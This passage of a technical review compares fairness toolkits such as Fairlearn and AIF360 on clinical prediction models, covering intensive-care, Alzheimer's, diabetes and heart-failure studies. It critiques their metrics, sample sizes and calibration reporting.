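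Some of FairCareAI's defaults are too lenient for the comparisons in this report. The minimum subgroup size is 100 patients, which at a base rate of 10% includes only ten with the outcome. By KAISEN's formula, with a TPR of 0.8, the smallest TPR gap the audit could reliably detect between two such groups is about 0.5, five times FairCareAI's limit. The minimum is also far below the one Van Calster and colleagues give for a calibration curve.

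The standard figures in FairCareAI's short report for governance committees show AUC, TPR, FPR and the share flagged for each protected attribute, but calibration only for the whole population. The full technical report can break calibration down by group. A committee that relies on the short version could approve a switch from logistic regression to a neural network without seeing whether the new model's predicted risks are still accurate for each group of patients.

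## What toolkits have shown on recent clinical cohorts

Researchers who audit or correct clinical models usually use one toolkit, so few studies compare two on the same patients. The closest is *Analyzing the Trade-off Between Fairness and Model Performance in Supervised Learning* (Silva and Berton, 2025), which applied corrections from both Fairlearn and AIF360 to MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database from a Boston hospital. The study used 24 laboratory values to predict heart failure, coronary artery disease and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It covered all three model classes, with boosted trees, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a small neural network.

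Fairlearn supplied correlation removal and, for the network only, adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict each patient's group. AIF360 supplied equalized odds post-processing, which changes some of the trained model's flags. The table gives results for heart failure by sex, in percentage points. The gaps are calculated from the absolute and relative improvements that Silva and Berton report.

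| | Boosted trees | Linear SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gap, no correction | 3.9 | 4.9 | 11.8 |
| TPR gap, correlation removal (Fairlearn) | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| TPR gap, post-processing (AIF360) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy change, correlation removal | −1.8 | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| Accuracy change, post-processing | −3.9 | −5.6 | −2.1 |

Before correction, the network's gap was about three times that of the boosted trees. AIF360's method brought the gaps for all three classifiers below or close to one point, but it reduced accuracy more than the other correction did. For heart failure by sex, both fairness measures improved in all six combinations of classifier and correction, although Silva and Berton write that improving one measure tends to worsen the other.

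Other results were less consistent. Post-processing did not change the TPR gap of the SVM that predicted ketoacidosis. Adversarial training cut the network's TPR gap for heart failure by 92% but widened it by 35% for coronary disease, and accuracy for heart failure fell from 85.7% to 74%. If the study's tables all refer to sex, post-processing reduced the network's FPR gap for heart failure only from 28 points to about 16, while the other two classifiers ended below one point. That would resemble the opioid study, where group thresholds failed only for the network. But the tables give slightly different accuracy losses for the same correction, so they may not describe the same comparison.

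These results don't show which toolkit is better. Fairlearn's methods acted before or during training and AIF360's acted afterwards, so any difference between the toolkits is also a difference between kinds of correction. Both packages offer adversarial training, and running both versions would have been a fairer test. The study also didn't compare the toolkits as auditing tools, since it measured every model with the same two formulas. What it calls equalized odds is only the FPR gap.

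The results are also uncertain. Silva and Berton used one random seed and report no confidence intervals or calibration results. They balanced the data by creating artificial patients and deleting patients who resembled the opposite class. They write in one passage that they balanced only the training data, but in another that they split the data after balancing. In that case, the test set would contain artificial patients and too few difficult ones, which would inflate the accuracies. The MIMIC-III data are old, covering admissions from 2001 to 2012.

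### Newer intensive-care records

No one seems to have repeated this comparison on newer records. The nearest recent study, *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026), used MIMIC-IV to predict death in intensive care. It compared several corrections on one LSTM, so neither the toolkit nor the model class varied. The test set had 4,400 stays and 494 deaths.

Reweighting the training records, one of the corrections, brought the FPR close to zero in every group. It also lowered the median TPR across ethnic groups to between 0.15 and 0.45, compared with roughly 0.70 to 0.96 for the uncorrected model and the other corrections. Al Noman and colleagues conclude that reweighting looks good on FPR, accuracy and AUC but bad on TPR.

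A difference in score levels could explain much of this. Every model used a cutoff of 0.5. The uncorrected model had FPRs of 0.23 to 0.31 across insurance groups. With a TPR of about 0.8 and a death rate of 11%, only 25% to 31% of the patients it flagged would have died, whereas at least half would have died if the model were calibrated. Reweighting may only have lowered inflated scores, in which case a lower cutoff would restore much of the TPR. Comparing the models at cutoffs that flag equal numbers of patients would show whether reweighting did any real harm.

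The study also shows that newer data quickly become sparse when auditors combine attributes. Combining ethnicity, sex and insurance produces 30 groups, with a median of five deaths per group. Among Black women, the TPR was 0.94 for those with Medicare and 0.40 for those in the "Other" insurance category, but the second figure is based on five deaths.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for checking healthcare models before deployment, compares two audit tools on one model. Fairlearn 0.13 measured an AUC gap of 0.031 between racial groups. RISED's own tool, which also compared patients by sex, age and insurance, measured a largest gap of 0.059. Adding groups can raise the largest gap but not lower it, so the disagreement comes from how the tools grouped patients, and an auditor could remove it by giving both the same groups.

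### Sex bias in Alzheimer's diagnosis

Several studies have used AIF360's corrections with more than one classifier. In the broadest, *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) trained logistic regression, an SVM, a random forest and XGBoost to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from mild cognitive impairment, with men as the privileged group. The 757 people in their cohort came from a long-running US research project; 157 had Alzheimer's disease and 600 had mild cognitive impairment.

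Three of the five corrections work with any of these classifiers: reweighing, reject-option classification and the disparate impact remover. The disparate impact remover shifts each feature until its distribution looks alike in women and men but keeps the ranking within each sex. The table gives what the study calls the equalized odds difference. The values are negative, which that measure can't be, so they are probably equal opportunity differences (women minus men).

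| Classifier | No correction | Reweighing | Disparate impact remover | Reject option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.036 | −0.004 | −0.003 | 0.027 |
| SVM | −0.129 | −0.129 | −0.131 | −0.098 |
| Random forest | −0.194 | −0.194 | −0.194 | −0.097 |
| XGBoost | −0.134 | −0.102 | −0.132 | −0.134 |

Before correction, all four classifiers apparently missed more women than men with the disease. The gap ranged from 0.036 to 0.194, and no correction helped every classifier. For example, reject-option classification halved the forest's gap but left XGBoost's unchanged.

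These contrasts mean little because there are so few patients. A 30% test set would hold about 47 people with Alzheimer's disease, about 20 of them women, so correctly identifying one more woman would raise the women's TPR by about five percentage points. The improvement in logistic regression from −0.036 to −0.003 is smaller than that. Neufang and colleagues report intervals only for the uncorrected logistic regression, and its interval runs from −0.19 to 0.13, which includes almost every other value in the table.

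The two remaining corrections act during training. For adversarial debiasing, the researchers trained models with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the best combination of performance and fairness. Its balanced accuracy was 88.9%, and its disparate impact of 0.997 looks almost perfectly fair. But its TPR gap was −0.165, more than four times as large as that of the uncorrected logistic regression. Disparate impact doesn't reveal this gap because it compares only the share of each group flagged, regardless of who has the disease. When a fifth of people have the disease, a TPR gap of 0.165 changes the share flagged by only about 0.03, and small differences in false alarms or in the base rate can offset that.

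Adversarial debiasing also replaces the classifier with a neural network, and the study has no uncorrected network for comparison. The method's result therefore combines the effects of the correction, the change in model class, and choosing the best of 100 runs.

Mitigation reversed the disparity in the dataset and left its size almost unchanged, although the abstract reports this as a reduction. Disparate impact, for which 1 is the fair value, fell from 1.167 to 0.823, and the underlying difference in rates went from 0.038 to −0.036. The baseline figures for logistic regression also need checking, because a disparate impact of 0.997 allows a statistical parity difference of at most about 0.003 in magnitude, whereas the study reports −0.017. The study gives no calibration results by sex.

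### Diabetes and heart failure in Florida

An older study gives a clearer contrast between a linear and a tree-based model. *A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score for Identifying Increased Social Risk* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) predicted hospital admission within a year for 10,192 patients with type 2 diabetes at University of Florida Health. The inputs were social factors about the patient, such as housing and insurance, and about the neighbourhood, such as crime and access to food. The study fitted ridge regression (a penalized linear model) and XGBoost (a tree-based model), and used AIF360 for the fairness corrections.

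The study's main measure was the false negative rate (FNR), the share of admitted patients whom the model missed. The table gives each group's FNR divided by that of White patients. The study treats ratios from 0.80 to 1.25 as fair.

| Inputs | Black ÷ White: ridge | XGBoost | Hispanic ÷ White: ridge | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All social factors | 1.44 | 1.03 | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| Patient's own only | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
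| Neighbourhood only | 1.45 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 1.63 |

Ridge regression had a larger disparity than XGBoost in all six comparisons, although both models had an AUC of 0.72 with all the inputs. With those inputs, XGBoost passes for both groups and ridge fails for both, which is among the better clinical evidence that model class can change an audit's verdict. In the Alzheimer's results, by contrast, the linear model had the smallest gap.

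This result has three weaknesses. The study reports no intervals for the ratios, and only 495 patients were Hispanic. The researchers tried several ways of balancing the training data, so the two best models may have been trained on differently balanced samples. A model that flags few people also misses most admissions in every group, which pushes the ratio towards 1. If XGBoost flagged fewer patients at the chosen cutoff, that alone would explain some of its advantage.

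The choice of inputs mattered about as much as the choice of model. Adding neighbourhood data to ridge regression raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02, but it raised the Black–White ratio from 1.18 to 1.44 and lowered the Hispanic–White ratio from 1.73 to 1.32.

Huang and colleagues then tried three corrections on the ridge model. The disparate impact remover lowered the Black–White ratio from 1.44 to 1.07 and the AUC from 0.72 to 0.71. XGBoost without any correction had a slightly better ratio, 1.03. For Hispanic patients, the disparate impact remover and adversarial debiasing both overcorrected, leaving White patients worse off. AIF360's version of calibrated equalized odds, the method of Pleiss and colleagues, brought the Black–White ratio closest to 1 but cut the AUC from 0.72 to 0.55, which made the model nearly useless.

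Some loss was to be expected, because that method replaces some patients' scores with their group's base rate. The balanced training data may have made the loss worse, because training on such data inflates a model's scores. Patients who received the true base rate would then have dropped to the bottom of the ranking. A hospital that tries this correction should recalibrate the model first. The study reports admission rates by risk level for the whole cohort, but not by race.

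Some of the same researchers later applied these three corrections to heart failure at the same health system. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure*, predicted readmission or death within six months for 6,207 patients treated from 2016 to 2022. They trained logistic regression and XGBoost separately on the 1,417 patients whose hearts still pumped out a normal share of their blood (preserved ejection fraction) and the 4,790 whose hearts did not (reduced ejection fraction).

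| Subtype | Groups | FNR ratio before | Correction | FNR ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Black ÷ White | 0.78 | Disparate impact remover | 0.87 |
| Reduced | Hispanic ÷ White | 1.22 | Adversarial debiasing | 0.99 |

By the study's limits of 0.80 to 1.25, only the first row changes from fail to pass. The model had missed fewer Black patients than White ones, so the correction may have brought the ratio closer to 1 by making the model miss more Black patients. Publishing each group's FNR next to the ratio would show whether this happened.

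Either change could be due to chance. A 20% test set for the smaller subtype has about 283 patients. If 40 Black and 40 White patients in it had the outcome, and the model missed half of those White patients, a ratio of 0.78 would have a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.3. Yeh and colleagues give no intervals. The Hispanic ratio is even harder to judge, because the cohort's reported racial and ethnic shares add up to 126%, or 99.6% without the Hispanic share.

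The main results appear to be for logistic regression, and the breakdown by model is in a supplement, so the article itself doesn't compare model classes. The researchers cite the AIF360 paper and say that the methods are available in open-source toolkits, but they don't name the one they used. They report that calibration curves for the subgroups improved after correction, but don't give slopes or errors.

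### What two reviews found

These weaknesses are common. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022. Researchers judged their own correction effective in 30 studies and ineffective in three, and saw no effect in two. The studies shared no definition or threshold of success, and none had tested its correction in real care. Gadhoumi and colleagues suspect that failures often go unpublished. The Alzheimer's study shows another way a high success rate can arise, since a team that computes five fairness measures for a dozen corrected models will nearly always find some improvement.

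The second review is *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026). It found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications. Only 19 were designed for health care, and 33 depend on a decision threshold. Researchers rarely reported confidence intervals for the metrics.

Matos and colleagues advise against reporting equalized odds as a single number because it combines two kinds of error, but they consider TPR and FPR gaps useful when reported together. For calibration, they recommend a plot for each subgroup alongside any summary measure. Only eight of the 35 studies in the other review used calibration to assess fairness. This may be partly because the toolkits lack built-in calibration checks, which *seeBias* (2025), a paper on another audit tool, also notes.

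Only one of the 63 metrics measures clinical usefulness. It is the net benefit in each subgroup:

net benefit = TPR × p − FPR × (1 − p) × w

Here p is the subgroup's base rate and w is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding a case. In principle, w equals the odds at the decision threshold. Applied to the MIMIC-IV results, the formula shows that the choice between models depends on w. Take a death rate of 11.2%, an uncorrected model with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.25, and a reweighted model with a TPR of 0.3 and no false alarms. If a false alarm matters as much as a missed death (w = 1), the net benefits are −0.13 and 0.03, so the reweighted model is better. If finding one death is worth ten false alarms (w = 0.1), the net benefits are 0.07 and 0.03, so the uncorrected model is better. The two models are equal when finding one death is worth about four false alarms.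 TPR and FPR gaps don't account for the relative harm of a false alarm, so a correction can shrink both gaps and still leave every group with a less useful model.

### Separating toolkit, metric, model class and cohort

The table sets out the four studies that applied toolkit corrections to more than one classifier.

| Study | Toolkit | Model classes | Fairness measure | Intervals for gaps | Subgroup calibration |
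|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Berton, MIMIC-III | Fairlearn and AIF360 | Linear, trees, network | TPR and FPR gaps | None | Not reported |
| Neufang and colleagues, Alzheimer's | AIF360 | Linear, SVM, trees, adversarial network | TPR gap, disparate impact and others | One uncorrected model | Not reported |
| Huang and colleagues, diabetes | AIF360 | Linear, trees | FNR ratio | None | Not reported |
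| Yeh and colleagues, heart failure | Not named | Linear, trees | FNR ratio | None | Curves, no figures |

None of these studies can isolate the effect of the toolkit. Only one used two toolkits, and it never took the same correction from both. Two toolkits that apply the same formula to the same groups should get the same audit results, but it is still unclear whether their implementations of the same correction behave alike.

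The effect of the metric is the easiest to see, because a study can compute several metrics from one set of predictions. For example, the same predictions from the adversarial model for Alzheimer's disease look nearly perfect on disparate impact but poor on the TPR gap.

The diabetes and Alzheimer's studies each compared classifiers on the same patients, but neither matched the number of patients flagged or tested whether the classifiers' gaps differed. The two studies also rank linear and tree-based models differently. That could reflect the cohorts, the measures, the cutoffs or chance, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

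Cohort effects are the hardest to isolate. The heart-failure study comes closest because it applied one procedure to two subtypes within one hospital system. It highlighted a disparity for Black patients in one subtype and for Hispanic patients in the other. But the uncertainty was wide and the study highlighted a different correction for each subtype, so the results only weakly suggest that disparities depend on the disease.

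A better design tests each of several classifiers with each of several corrections on the same patients. The opioid study did this with four classifiers and three corrections, though it used both Fairlearn and AIF360. *FairSelect* offers seven types of classifier and twelve corrections in one program, and an analyst can apply the corrections alone or in combination. On synthetic data built to contain one known bias at a time, the matching correction generally reduced that bias, and combinations reduced disparities more on average. On real patients with atrial fibrillation, the effects varied widely: some combinations improved both fairness and accuracy, while others did nothing or made things worse. A correction's success on data with a single planted bias is therefore a poor guide to its effect on hospital records, which may contain several biases of unknown size.
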